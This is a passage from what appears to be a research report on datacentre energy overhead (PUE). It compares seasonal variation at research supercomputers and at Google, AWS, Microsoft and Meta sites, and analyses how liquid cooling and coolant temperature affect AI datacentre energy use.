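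| Summit, Tennessee, 2020 | Mild winters, hot humid summers | Water at 21 °C, towers, some chiller use | 5–6 MW | 1.07 (est.) | 1.22 | Not reported |
| ESIF, Colorado, 2016–17 | Cold winters, dry summers | Water at 24 °C, no chillers | 0.9 MW | 1.034 (whole year) | Below 1.14 (est.) | Not reported |
| Research Support Facility, Colorado, to 2015 | Cold winters, dry summers | Air, with outside air and evaporation | 0.2 MW | 1.1–1.2 | 1.2–1.4 | Not reported |
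| Rutherford Appleton, England, 2020–22 | Mild all year | Not reported | 1.2 MW | 1.28 (lowest) | 1.45 (highest) | Not reported |
| Massachusetts university centre, 2014–15 | Cold winters, warm humid summers | Towers, with chillers in summer | Under 1 MW | 1.30 (chillers off) | 1.41 (chillers on) | Nearly flat in April |

Lincoln Laboratory's PUE rose by an unusually large 0.44 from January to July, compared with a rise of about 0.15 at Summit and a full range of 0.17 at Rutherford Appleton. Part of the gap arises because some groups report single months and others report seasonal averages, which are less extreme. But monthly values at the Massachusetts university centre spanned only 0.22, half of Lincoln Laboratory's range, in what is probably a similar climate.

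The two Massachusetts sites also differed in the cool months, when Lincoln Laboratory's overhead was about a sixth of the university centre's. A site with very low overhead in winter has more room for it to rise in summer. The university centre, which had a light computing load, carried a large fixed overhead all year, and its chillers added a smaller amount.

The daily column is mostly empty, so there is much less evidence for how much PUE changes between day and night than between seasons. Lincoln Laboratory's 7.3% comes from one site in one year, so applying it elsewhere would be a guess.

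### What these sites can show about AI campuses

Lincoln Laboratory's record is good evidence for the pattern of variation. Overhead was low and steady in winter, varied most within the day in mild months, and stayed high through the night in July. That pattern is expected from the physics at any site that can run without chillers for part of the year, so a new AI campus with a similar threshold should show it too, though perhaps in different months.

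Past measurements are poor evidence for how much overhead will vary at a new campus, because the variation depends on the design. At Oak Ridge the weather stayed much the same while the designs changed. Summit's predecessor, Titan, used water at 5.5 °C and ran chillers all the time. Rogers gives annual PUEs of up to about 1.4 for the laboratory's machines of that era, and estimates that an air-cooled system there could do no better. Summit ran chillers for a fifth of the hours and averaged 1.11. Frontier takes water at about 30 °C, and its PUE ranged from 1.03 to 1.10 in the 2023 measurements that Jadhav and Liu (2026) analysed in *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*.

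Recent AI hardware often needs liquid cooling because each rack draws so much power, so many new sites resemble Summit or Frontier more than an air-cooled hall. Their overhead can still vary by season. *Maximizing Compute Capacity in AI Data Centers* (2026) includes simulated hourly PUEs for a liquid-cooled AI datacentre in Virginia and in Texas. Although the design follows best practice, its cooling power is substantially higher in summer at both locations. The modelled site doesn't spray water to help its coolers on hot days, so its summer overhead is probably higher than it would be with cooling towers like Summit's.

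The sites also differ in scale and load. Summit's 5 to 6 MW is the largest load in the table, while the West Texas campus that Haggi and Morankar simulated draws about 800 MW. Size alone need not change the ratio much, because a large campus can repeat the same cooling plant many times. A steady training load removes some of the variation that Summit's mixed jobs caused, leaving the weather as the main source.

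A developer estimating the range for a new site would therefore do better to start from its water temperature, its cooling equipment and a local weather file than to scale Lincoln Laboratory's percentages. Measurements from the research sites are more useful for checking the estimate. For example, a model that predicts a summer PUE of 1.05 for a plant like Summit's, in weather like Tennessee's, is probably missing something.

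## How much do companies and their sites differ?

Companies train the largest AI models at sites much bigger than the research centres that have published daily and seasonal swings in their energy overhead. Google's record is the most detailed of any company's, and lists PUE by campus for every quarter from early 2022 to early 2026.

Across Google's whole fleet, the seasonal change in PUE is small and regular. PUE was 1.08 in the first quarter of every year from 2023 to 2026, and 1.11 or 1.12 in the third quarter of every year from 2023 to 2025. In 2025, the overhead for every 100 MWh of computing rose from about 8 MWh in the first quarter to about 11 MWh in the third, an increase of roughly 40%. Because Google rounds PUE to two decimal places, the true increase could be anywhere from a quarter to a half.

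Individual campuses differ much more. In the table, Q1 is January to March.

| Campus | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storey County, Nevada | 1.09 | 1.16 | 1.22 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Henderson, Nevada | 1.07 | 1.09 | 1.12 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Changhua, Taiwan | 1.10 | 1.14 | 1.16 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Council Bluffs, Iowa | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.14 | 1.09 | 1.10 |
| Omaha, Nebraska | 1.06 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
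| Lancaster, Ohio | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Dublin, Ireland | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Singapore | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Whole fleet | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

Google lists energy overhead for 32 campuses in both the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. At 17 of them, the two figures differ by 0.02 or less. The summer figure is higher by 0.03 to 0.07 at another 14, and by 0.11 at Storey County.

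PUE can be steady even in a hot climate. Singapore is hot and humid all year, so its campus has a fairly high overhead that hardly changes. Dublin is mild all year, and its campus has a lower overhead that is also steady. Taiwan has hot summers and cooler winters, and its campus's PUE varies by 0.06. In both 2024 and 2025, Google's campus in Chile had its highest PUE in the first quarter, which is summer there, but the gap was only 0.01 or 0.02, close to the rounding error.

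Google's four sites around Omaha have practically the same weather but different PUEs. In the third quarter of 2025, PUE was 1.04 in Omaha, 1.11 in the suburb of Papillion, and 1.14 and 1.10 at the two sites across the Missouri River in Council Bluffs. The Omaha site's PUE did not rise in summer. Google doesn't list the cooling systems next to the figures, so the differences could come from the design, the water temperature or the computing load, but not from the climate.

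The cooling system is the likely reason for Storey County's high peak PUE. Epoch AI's *Google Storey County* (2026), an entry in the research group's directory of AI datacentres, describes the campus as one of Google's rare dry-cooled sites, probably because water is scarce in Nevada. The Henderson campus, next to Las Vegas, has hotter summers, but its PUE peaked at 1.12, against 1.22 at Storey County. The two were only 0.02 apart in the first quarter of 2025, as expected with dry cooling, because its disadvantage grows with air temperature. Epoch AI estimates that the computers at Storey County can draw 161 MW. At full load, a PUE of 1.22 instead of 1.11 adds about 18 MW.

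### Telling the season from other causes

Comparing summer with winter at one campus can mislead if something else changed in between. Comparing the same quarter in different years removes most of the weather and leaves the other causes. These are first-quarter figures for four campuses that opened fairly recently:

| Campus | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, second facility | 1.23 | 1.19 | 1.16 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
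| Papillion, Nebraska | 1.18 | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Midlothian, Texas | 1.16 | 1.11 | 1.09 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Storey County, Nevada | – | 1.18 | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.11 |

The second Singapore facility is the clearest case of start-up overhead, because the weather there barely changes. Its PUE fell by 0.09 in three years, most likely because it filled with computers and its engineers finished adjusting the plant. Papillion's PUE fell by 0.11 in four years. At a typical Google campus, the start-up overhead is therefore larger than the summer rise, and it takes two or three years to disappear.

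Low load at new sites probably explains the two highest PUEs in Google's latest quarter, 1.26 in London and 1.22 in Mesa, Arizona. Neither campus has a full year of data. Hot weather is an unlikely cause, because the quarter ran from January to March, when London is cold and Arizona is mild. The established campuses in Dublin and Henderson were both at 1.08. Mesa's first summer will be hard to interpret, because the heat will push its PUE up while the growing load pulls it down. Other new sites started lower. Lancaster was at 1.04 in the first quarter Google listed it, and Red Oak, Texas, was at 1.10.

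Season and growth both affect the PUE at Storey County. Season is the better explanation for the 1.22 in the third quarter of 2025, because the campus also had a PUE of 1.22 in the third quarter of 2024, and it fell to 1.11 the following quarter in both years. Some of the 2025 figure could still be a start-up penalty, since Epoch AI dates the opening of the second building to about the end of June 2025. Growth has coincided with a lower PUE over a longer period. Epoch AI gives 1.29 for the third quarter of 2022 and 1.24 a year later, by which time the first building's power capacity had grown by about 75%.

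Google's campus in Lenoir, North Carolina, had a PUE of 1.24 in the third quarter of 2024, against 1.12 in the same quarter of both 2023 and 2025. Google's campuses in South Carolina, Tennessee and Georgia were at 1.12 or 1.13 that quarter, about the same as in other years, so an unusually hot summer can't be the cause. Google gives no reason for the rise. A fault, a long maintenance job or a sharp fall in computing load could each have doubled the overhead, as maintenance did at Summit one February. Lenoir was back at 1.08 in the fourth quarter of 2024.

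### What a quarterly figure hides

A quarter has about 2,200 hours, so even a severe heatwave barely changes the average PUE. If a site runs at 1.50 for 100 hours of a summer quarter and at 1.21 for the rest, its quarterly PUE is 1.22. Those 100 hours determine how much power the site needs, but they raise the published figure by only 0.01.

An average PUE also hides the daily swing. A site that spends half its hours at 1.10 and half at 1.34 averages 1.22, and so does a site that stays at 1.22 day and night. A developer who could move work into the night would save a lot of energy at the first site and none at the second, even though both would publish the same figure.

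Quarterly figures also understate seasonal variation. The second quarter combines a cool April with a hot June, and the third includes the milder second half of September, so published quarters differ less than the hottest and coldest months do. Rounding hides further variation at the most efficient sites. Lancaster's 1.04 could be anything from 1.035 to 1.045, so its overhead could rise by more than 25% between winter and summer without changing the published figure.

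The twelve-month average has a different weakness because it spreads one-off events over a year. Lenoir's twelve-month PUE rose from 1.10 to 1.13 after the bad quarter and stayed there until mid-2025, long after the site had recovered. A customer who relied on that figure in the spring of 2025 would have overestimated the overhead by about a third.

### What the other large companies publish

*Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, a 2026 review, collected the efficiency figures that the world's twenty largest datacentre operators publish. Thirteen report fleet averages for both PUE and water usage effectiveness (WUE), and the other seven publish no WUE. The review ranks Meta first and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, second on the two measures combined. AWS paid for the review, although its authors kept control of the analysis.

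The companies' own figures cover different years and sets of buildings. The table uses Microsoft's page on datacentre efficiency, Amazon's *Sustainability Report 2025 AWS Summary*, Meta's *Environmental Data Index* (2025) and Google's record.

| Company | Latest fleet PUE | Period | Sites covered | Most detailed figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.09 | April 2025 to March 2026 | Large sites in stable operation | Campus, by quarter |
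| Microsoft | 1.17 | July 2024 to June 2025 | Fully owned sites open for 12 months | Three world regions, by year |
| AWS | 1.14 | 2025 | Sites that AWS operates | Cloud region, by year |
| Meta | 1.08 | 2024 | Not broken down | Whole fleet, by year |

Only Google's figures show how overhead varies by season. Microsoft's reporting year runs from July to June, so it splits each northern summer between two years.

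Microsoft's fleet PUE rose slightly, from 1.16 to 1.17, although the company expects it to fall as its datacentres reach full capacity. The rise came from Asia-Pacific, which went from 1.25 to 1.28, while the Americas and the combined Europe, Middle East and Africa region stayed at 1.16. Water use in Asia-Pacific rose about eightfold over the same year, from 0.03 to 0.25 litres per kWh. More evaporative cooling at the same sites should have lowered the PUE, so it is more likely that the set of sites changed. Each year, new buildings complete twelve months of operation and bring their start-up overhead into the average.

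Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026) lists the electricity and water used by the company's own datacentres in each location. Those around Boydton, Virginia, used 3.1 terawatt-hours of electricity in the year to June 2025, and those around Phoenix used 0.95. Miller (2026), in *Microsoft Shares Data Center Campus Power and Water Usage*, writes that he can't remember an earlier disclosure of power use by campus, because companies had long treated such data as a trade secret. The fact sheet doesn't give the share of each location's electricity that reached the computers, so readers can't use it to calculate a PUE.

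AWS measures its energy overhead in far more detail than it publishes. AWS's *Power Usage Effectiveness (PUE) Methodology* (2024) describes a system that calculates PUE every minute and tracks daily, weekly, monthly and twelve-month trends. According to Data Center Dynamics' *AWS global data centers achieved PUE of 1.15 in 2023* (2024), the company released no PUE figures until December 2024. It now gives yearly averages in fact sheets for the places where it operates, such as its *India Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026), *Sweden Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026) and *Malaysia Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026).

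| AWS region | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm | 1.12 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| North America (average) | 1.14 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| Northern California | 1.17 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Asia-Pacific (average) | 1.28 | 1.27 | 1.25 |
| Jakarta | 1.35 | 1.40 | 1.29 |
| Mumbai | 1.44 | 1.42 | 1.40 |
| Hyderabad | 1.50 | 1.46 | 1.43 |

Hyderabad's overhead is almost five times Stockholm's. Climate must explain part of the gap, but it can't explain all of it. Jakarta and Singapore are both hot and humid all year, yet AWS's Jakarta region has a PUE of 1.29 and Google's Singapore campus has one of 1.12. AWS (2026) also reports that Jakarta's PUE fell by 0.11 in a single year, and the weather there is too steady to cause that. London has cool summers, but its PUE was 1.23 in 2025 according to AWS's *United Kingdom Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026), higher than the 1.18 that AWS reports for Northern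 California. For its region in the state of Georgia, AWS gives only a designed PUE, of 1.08.

Metering is unlikely to explain why AWS's fleet average is 0.05 higher than Google's. Google counts losses in servers' power cords as overhead, but AWS, which measures IT energy at the intermediate level, does not. That difference should lower AWS's figure relative to Google's.

Meta's fleet PUE was 1.08 in 2022, 2023 and 2024. The company lists electricity use for each site but gives only one PUE for all of them. Its total electricity use rose from 11.5 to 18.4 terawatt-hours over those three years, so its overhead grew much larger even though the PUE did not change. Harder (2026) reports in *Meta rethinks climate goal as AI emissions soar 45%* that Meta's greenhouse gas emissions then rose by 45% in 2025.

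### Developers that rent their computing

Some AI developers do much of their training in datacentres that other companies own. Amazon, for example, names Anthropic and OpenAI as AWS customers. A customer can measure or estimate what its own servers draw, but the datacentre's owner meters the cooling and power losses. The customer therefore has to use the owner's figure to work out the overhead of a training run.

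Applying a company's global average to one region can cause a large error. If a developer used 100 MWh for computing in AWS's Mumbai region, the global average would give an overhead of 14 MWh, while the regional average would give 40 MWh. Neither average accounts for the season. AWS has the data to calculate the overhead for the exact weeks of the run, and a large customer could ask for that figure in its contract.

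Colocation companies, which rent space, power and cooling to many customers for their own equipment, also tend to have higher overheads. One of them, Equinix, gives an average PUE of 1.37 for 2025 in its *Environmental initiatives*. According to the review of the twenty largest operators, colocation sites are harder to run efficiently because the company has to cool whatever its customers install, and one customer's need for cold air can set the temperature for a whole room. A company that controls both its servers and its buildings can choose hardware that tolerates warm air or water and design the cooling to match.

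The tenant's overhead also depends on the site's other customers, because PUE rises when their computers are idle, even if the tenant's training run hasn't changed.

The companies with the lowest PUEs are renting more space too. Leased datacentres used 11% of Meta's datacentre electricity in 2020 and 17% in 2024. Google is also using more colocation (Shih, 2026, *Google reports 2Q26 results*). Microsoft's PUE excludes leased sites. As companies lease more of their capacity, their published PUEs become a weaker guide to the overhead of any one job, because the job may run in a building that the average doesn't cover.

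### Industry averages

When a landlord gives no PUE figure, analysts fall back on an industry average. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) puts the average in its latest annual survey at 1.52. Weighting sites by capacity lowers it to 1.36. New facilities often report 1.3 or lower, but the many older and smaller ones raise the unweighted average.

Uptime's survey asks each operator for the PUE of only its largest datacentre (Dietrich and Donnellan, 2025, *Mapping PUE trends by data center region, age and size*). Smaller sites are usually less efficient, so an average over every datacentre would probably be higher than 1.52.

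A company's reported saving in overhead depends on which average it is compared with. Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society* reports an 83% saving relative to the simple average in Uptime's 2025 survey. The saving is 75% relative to the capacity-weighted average of 1.36, which is a fairer baseline for a company whose sites are all large.

AI datacentres have a lower average than datacentres overall. Epoch AI's *Estimation* cites Berkeley Lab's 2024 national report, which put the US average for 2023 at 1.14 for specialised AI facilities and 1.43 for all datacentres. The 2026 edition gives 1.145 and 1.45 for 2024. These are modelled estimates, so changes this small don't mean that efficiency got worse.

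Epoch AI uses the 0.29 gap between the two averages to estimate the PUE of AI sites in other years, and then to calculate the peak power of computing clusters around the world. It multiplies the chips' rated power by 1.82 to account for the rest of the servers and the network, and then by the PUE. A cluster of 1,000 of the 10.2 kW nodes described earlier would need 11.6 MW at a PUE of 1.14. This is a reasonable way to compare hundreds of clusters, but it uses a yearly average PUE to calculate peak demand. At Storey County's summer PUE, the same cluster would need 12.4 MW.

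### Reporting rules and limits

In the European Union, the revised Energy Efficiency Directive requires datacentre operators to report their energy and water use. *The fallacy of sustainable Generative AI* (Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2026) cites early results with an average PUE of 1.36, or 1.21 for sites above 10 MW. These are annual figures, so they can show differences between countries and site sizes but not between summer and winter.

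Onitiu and colleagues also put national PUE targets in China, Singapore and Germany at about 1.2 to 1.3. A site can meet a limit on its yearly average while exceeding that limit for months. Storey County's twelve-month PUE of 1.15 would meet a limit of 1.2, even though its PUE was above 1.2 through the summer of 2025.

A single limit is also harder to meet in a warm place. AWS's Stockholm region would meet a limit of 1.2, while its Indian regions would miss it by a wide margin. A regulator could set a looser target for hot regions, because operators can't control the climate once a site is built. However, Google's Singapore campus would pass with 1.12 in one of the least favourable climates, which is an argument against a looser target.

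Onitiu and colleagues object to PUE targets for a different reason. They argue that the ratio rewards operators for building ever larger facilities, which get the best scores, while total energy and water use keep growing. The European averages are consistent with large sites scoring better, but they are weaker evidence that operators build large sites in order to score well, because demand for AI computing would be enough to explain the expansion.

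Onitiu and colleagues' concern about water is easier to support with figures. Suppose a regulator set a PUE limit of 1.10 for both of Google's Nevada campuses. Henderson would pass, with a twelve-month PUE of 1.09, but Storey County would fail because its dry coolers raise its PUE. The simplest way for Storey County to comply would be to switch to evaporative cooling, which would consume water in a desert. Onitiu and colleagues want regulators to publish the trade-off between PUE and water use and to consider local water stress when judging a site's efficiency.

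## What does liquid cooling of AI hardware change?

Liquid cooling lets chips be cooled with liquid so warm that outdoor air can cool it on all but the hottest days. Chillers cause most of the seasonal and daily swing in overhead, so a site that rarely needs them should have a nearly level PUE all year. The remaining swing depends on the water temperature the hardware can tolerate and on how much of the heat the liquid does not remove. Warm coolant also makes the chips use more electricity, which PUE does not count as overhead.

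### How warm liquid can cool a hot chip

A chip heats up until it loses heat to the coolant as fast as it produces it. Water absorbs over 3,000 times as much heat as the same volume of air for the same temperature rise, and a cold plate brings the water within millimetres of the chip, so the chip gets only moderately hotter than the water.

*Cooling Matters* (Latif, Shafique and colleagues, 2025) compared a liquid-cooled node with an air-cooled one, each with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. With 20 °C water supplying the cold plates, the liquid-cooled GPUs ran at 41 to 50 °C under load, or 21 to 30 degrees above the water. The air-cooled GPUs, in a room at 21 to 22 °C, ran at 54 to 72 °C. If the gap between the GPUs and the water stayed the same with 45 °C water, the liquid-cooled GPUs would reach about 66 to 75 °C, only a little hotter than the air-cooled ones.

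The cooling distribution unit lets the liquid in the cold plates flow at a different rate from the building's water. In Stanford University's simulation in *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus*, the rack coolant flows at about a quarter of the rate of the building's water, so at full load it warms by 20 °C in the racks while the building's water warms by 5 °C. The simulation allows a temperature gap of 2 °C across the unit.

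Masanet's example assumes 45 °C water, a 5 °C approach and cold plates connected directly to the dry cooler, so no chiller is needed until the outside air reaches 40 °C. A distribution unit between them that takes 2 °C lowers the limit to 38 °C. The size of the dry cooler matters even more because it affects the approach. Becker and colleagues assume an approach of 20 °F (11 °C), which would put the limit at about 34 °C even without a distribution unit. Summer afternoons in Dallas regularly pass 34 °C and less often pass 40 °C, so a 45 °C rating alone is not enough to tell whether a site there needs chillers.

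ASHRAE sorts liquid-cooled equipment into classes by the warmest building water it accepts: W17, W27, W32, W40, W45 and W+ (above 45 °C). Becker and colleagues write that most liquid-cooled systems still need W32 water or cooler. A dry cooler with a 5 °C approach can supply 32 °C water on its own only until the air reaches 27 °C. Much of the United States would therefore need chillers on summer days. A cooling tower with a 4 °C approach could supply it until the wet-bulb temperature reached 28 °C, which few places exceed for long. Bizo (2024), in *Performance expectations of liquid cooling need a reality check*, mentions larger liquid-cooled installations that reject heat only through dry coolers.

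### The heat that the liquid misses

In mixed racks, air still cools parts such as the memory, storage and power supplies, and estimates of how much heat the liquid captures differ. NREL tested a cluster called Yacumama at full load for 48 hours and found that the liquid captured up to 98.3% of the compute nodes' heat. Including the power shelf, which has no cold plates, the figure was 93.4%. The Stanford researchers assume 80% for a typical site and note that systems in practice may capture somewhat more than 70%.

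The heat that still reaches the room air matters because that air has to be much cooler than 45 °C, so the water that cools it often needs a chiller in summer. A chiller with a COP of 5 that runs only in summer adds 0.20 to the summer PUE if it removes all the computers' heat, 0.04 if it removes only the 20% that reaches the air, and 0.01 if that share is 5%. The seasonal swing in PUE is therefore roughly proportional to the share of heat that reaches the air.

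In the Stanford results for a 2.1 MW datacentre in Tampa, Florida, the dry cooler in the 45 °C design drew between 8.6 and 17 kW for a few days around the end of July, less than 1% of the computing load. The chiller and tower in a design with 12 °C water drew 260 to 386 kW, roughly a sixth of the load. Those runs assumed that only 5% of the heat went into the air, and they left out the equipment that would remove it. In the main case study, where 20% goes into the air and a small air-cooled chiller cools the room, cooling used about 18% as much energy as the IT equipment over the year. Since the dry cooler uses so little, most of that must go to the pumps and the room's chiller and fans.

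### Fifty-seven cities

Zhang and colleagues simulated liquid cooling with a typical year of weather in 57 cities, which cover all 19 ASHRAE climate zones. They varied the water temperature at the rack inlet from 20 to 50 °C, and modelled the site once with dry coolers and once with closed cooling towers, which spray water over the outside of a coil. Chillers provided the remaining cooling whenever the outdoor equipment could not cool the water enough.

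They then looked for the lowest inlet temperature at which every climate zone could use free cooling for at least 99.5% of the year.

| | Evaporative | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Inlet temperature for 99.5% free cooling in every zone | 33 °C | 49 °C |
| Lowest annual PUE | 1.074 | 1.071 |
| Median annual PUE | 1.083 | 1.075 |
| Highest annual PUE | 1.182 | 1.191 |
| Water used on site, litres per kWh | 0.38–2.63 | 0 |

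Abu Dhabi was the only individual city that needed warmer water, at 34 °C with evaporation and 50 °C without. The remaining 0.5% of the year is the 44 hottest or most humid hours. A dry-cooled site would reach the 99.5% mark on 77% of the world's land area with 45 °C water, and on 71% with 40 °C water.

PUE falls as the inlet water gets warmer, then levels off at about 1.07 or 1.08 once free cooling covers the whole year. Values near 1.19 occur in hot climates with cool inlet water. These are annual figures, but they imply that a site with water warm enough for year-round free cooling has no chiller season, so little can vary except the speed of its pumps and fans.

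Based on field data, Zhang and colleagues assume that fan power rises with the 1.5th power of airflow rather than the textbook cube. A fan at half airflow then uses 35% of its full power instead of 12.5%. Slowing the fans on cool days therefore saves less power, so the remaining difference between a cool day and a hot one is smaller in their model than it would be under the cube rule.

Dry cooling had the lower PUE in about three quarters of the combinations of climate and temperature, although evaporation cools better. This comes from assuming that the tower's spray pump runs at full power whenever the outdoor temperature is above 0 °C. At high inlet temperatures a dry cooler's fans can turn slowly, so the pump uses more power than it saves. An operator who switched the spray off in mild weather would lose little and might reverse the ranking.

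Switching the spray off in cooler weather would also save most of the water. When Zhang and colleagues raised the outdoor temperature at which the spray starts from 1 to 20 °C, median water use fell from 1.21 to 0.37 litres per kWh, and at 30 °C it was 0.03. A site would then use almost all of its remaining water in the hottest weeks. Becker and colleagues describe a real site, NLR, that applied the same idea and halved its water use to 0.7 litres per kWh by reusing heat and sending some of the rest to a dry cooler before the towers.

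The PUE of 1.07 is a best case. It assumes a 99% efficient UPS and no room air handlers, so in effect the liquid collects all the heat. The Stanford simulation assumes a 94% efficient UPS, which alone raises PUE by 0.05 compared with the 99% efficient one. Most of the remaining difference comes from the equipment that removes the heat left in the air.

### Why the lowest PUE can use more energy

A transistor lets a little current through even when it is switched off. This leakage does no computing and turns into heat, and it grows as the chip gets hotter. According to *Heat* (2025), the main part of it is proportional to:

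T² × e^(−b/T)

T is the chip's temperature in kelvin and b is a constant that depends on the transistor. With an illustrative b of 2,700, leakage slightly more than doubles between 50 and 75 °C. Warmer coolant makes the chip warmer, so extra leakage in the servers offsets part of the electricity saved in the cooling plant.

Zhang and colleagues used measurements of one cold-plate server to estimate how much server power rises with coolant temperature. The server ran a machine-learning training job with coolant at 24, 39 and 47 °C, and its power rose almost linearly, by about 0.28% per degree. Raising the inlet temperature by one degree therefore saves energy overall only if it lowers PUE by more than about 0.003.

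The table applies that slope to servers that draw 100 MW when cooled with 20 °C water. The PUE values are invented but within the study's range.

| Inlet water | Server power | PUE, mild place | Total, mild place | PUE, hot place | Total, hot place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 100.0 MW | 1.10 | 110.0 MW | 1.18 | 118.0 MW |
| 30 °C | 102.8 MW | 1.08 | 111.0 MW | 1.12 | 115.1 MW |
| 45 °C | 107.0 MW | 1.075 | 115.0 MW | 1.08 | 115.6 MW |

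In the mild location, 45 °C water gives the best PUE but the highest electricity use, because free cooling with cool water already covers most of the year and leaves little chiller power to save. In the hot location, warming the water from 20 to 30 °C saves more electricity than the chips lose to extra leakage, but warming it further to 45 °C does not. PUE also makes warm water look better than it is because leakage counts as IT energy, which increases the denominator.

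The full model gives the same pattern. With evaporative cooling, total energy use is lowest at a water inlet temperature of 31 °C in Hong Kong and 21 °C in San Francisco. Above those temperatures, PUE keeps falling or stays level.

These optimum temperatures depend on how one server responded to temperature, and other hardware may be more sensitive. In *Data Centers With Direct Liquid‐Cooled Servers*, Stahlhut, Sekulla and colleagues raised the average cooling temperature from 30 to 50 °C and measured an 8.5% rise in server power. That is about 0.4% per degree, 1.5 times Zhang and colleagues' figure, which would lower the optimum temperature. The heat that reached the coolant fell by 14.6%, because hot servers and pipes lose more heat to the room. A site with room air conditioning must remove that heat with colder water.

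Server performance did not change in their test, but *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026) argues that warm water often triggers automatic slowdowns that cancel the saving. This risk matters for training because chips that work in step all wait for the slowest one. However, the survey describes "hot water" as 18 to 25 °C, and liquid-cooled equipment commonly accepts water at 32 °C. At those temperatures, a badly fitted cold plate or too little flow would be a more likely cause of a slowdown than the water's temperature.

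The best water supply temperature also changes with the season. In January a cooling tower can often supply 20 °C water with almost no extra energy, which reduces the chips' leakage power. In August the same site may need 30 °C water to keep its chillers off. An operator who adjusts the supply temperature with the weather gets most of both savings, but the servers will draw slightly more power in summer for the same work. That increase counts as IT load, so a PUE chart would not show it as overhead.

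Sites that sell their waste heat have the opposite incentive in winter. Becker and colleagues find that reuse is most cost-effective when the water leaves the computers at a temperature of at least 55 to 60 °C. Frontier's waste heat is only 30 to 38 °C, and *Energy dataset of Frontier supercomputer for waste heat recovery* describes it as a poor match for ordinary heating systems unless a heat pump raises the temperature.

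### Where a 38% saving came from

The Stanford researchers compared their 45 °C design with an air-cooled datacentre in Tampa that did the same computing. Annual PUE fell from 1.43 to 1.25, on-site water use fell from 3.45 litres per kWh to zero, and total electricity use fell by 37.9%. The lower PUE alone would have cut electricity use by only about 13% (1.25 divided by 1.43 is 0.87). The rest of the saving comes from the IT equipment using less electricity, which is the denominator of PUE.

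| Energy per year | Air-cooled | 45 °C liquid | Share of the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT equipment, including server fans | about 16.5 GWh | about 11.7 GWh | 53% |
| Cooling plant | 6.1 GWh | 2.1 GWh | 44% |
| UPS losses and lighting | about 1.0 GWh | about 0.8 GWh | 3% |
| Total | 23.6 GWh | 14.7 GWh | |

The fans inside air-cooled servers count as IT equipment, and the liquid-cooled design removes them. If they counted as overhead, the air-cooled site's PUE would be about 2.0 instead of 1.43, and PUE would reflect the whole saving.

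But the simulated saving is probably too large. It implies that fans use about 29% of the air-cooled servers' electricity. Latif and colleagues measured a difference of 1 to 1.5 kW between their two nodes during training, which is 13 to 20% of the roughly 7.7 kW that Newkirk and colleagues measured as a node's average draw during GPT-3 training. If fans used 13 to 20% of the servers' electricity in Tampa and both PUE values stayed the same, the total saving would be 24 to 30%.

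Fans account for only part of the measured difference, because the liquid-cooled node also had cooler chips and a processor with fewer cores, both of which would lower its power. The test used water at 20 °C, so it doesn't show what happens at 45 °C. Latif works for Johnson Controls, which sells cooling equipment. On the other hand, the liquid-cooled node kept four of the usual eight fans to cool its remaining parts, while the Stanford model leaves 20% of the heat in the air and gives the servers no fans to move it.

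The model also keeps server power the same at every coolant temperature. This matters little in the comparison with the air-cooled baseline, because chips on 45 °C water would be about as hot as air-cooled ones. It matters more in the comparison between the two liquid-cooled designs, because the rack coolant is at 14 °C in the chilled-water design and 47 °C in the warm-water one. If server power rose by 0.28% per degree over that range, it would be about 9% higher in the warm-water design.

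Tampa's overhead also still varies in the simulation. The highest PUE fell from 1.68 to 1.48, still far above the annual average of 1.25. The simulated computing load drops to a quarter of its maximum for part of the year, so the highest PUE probably occurs when the load is light and the weather is hot.

### Frontier's record

Frontier, which followed Summit at Oak Ridge, is one of the best-documented large-scale tests of these ideas. In *So… You want to install an exscale supercomputer?*, Rogers gives its peak demand as 29 MW and its average as 18 MW. The computers transfer 95% of their heat directly to water, which the building can supply at up to 32 °C. Cooling towers alone cool this water, whereas Summit's building also has chilled water to help on humid days. Oak Ridge's wet-bulb temperature seldom goes much above 25 °C, so the towers can always make the water cold enough.

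Rogers reports an annual PUE of 1.03 for Frontier, lower than the best annual value Zhang and colleagues found for current systems. Rogers describes his figure as covering the mechanical systems, while the simulation also adds 0.02 for electrical losses and lighting. Frontier's cooling overhead is still smaller than the modelled cooling overhead of about 0.05, which suggests that the simulation somewhat overestimates the energy used by pumps and fans at a well-run site.

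The towers need about 200,000 gallons (757,000 litres) of make-up water a day. That would be 1.75 litres per kWh at the average load of 18 MW, which is in the upper half of the simulated range. If 200,000 gallons is the need at peak load, the true average is lower.

Jadhav and Liu studied almost 50,000 readings from Frontier, taken at ten-minute intervals in 2023. The computing load usually ranged from 8 to 29 MW, while the overhead stayed between 0.5 and 1.1 MW. PUE was close to 1.05 for most of the year and rose when the load was very low. It varied by only 0.07 across all seasons and loads, compared with a rise of 0.44 from January to July at Lincoln Laboratory.

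The gap between Jadhav and Liu's 1.05 and Rogers's 1.03 is largely due to load. They give an average of 12 MW for the year. An overhead of 0.7 MW gives a PUE of 1.06 at 12 MW and 1.04 at 18 MW.

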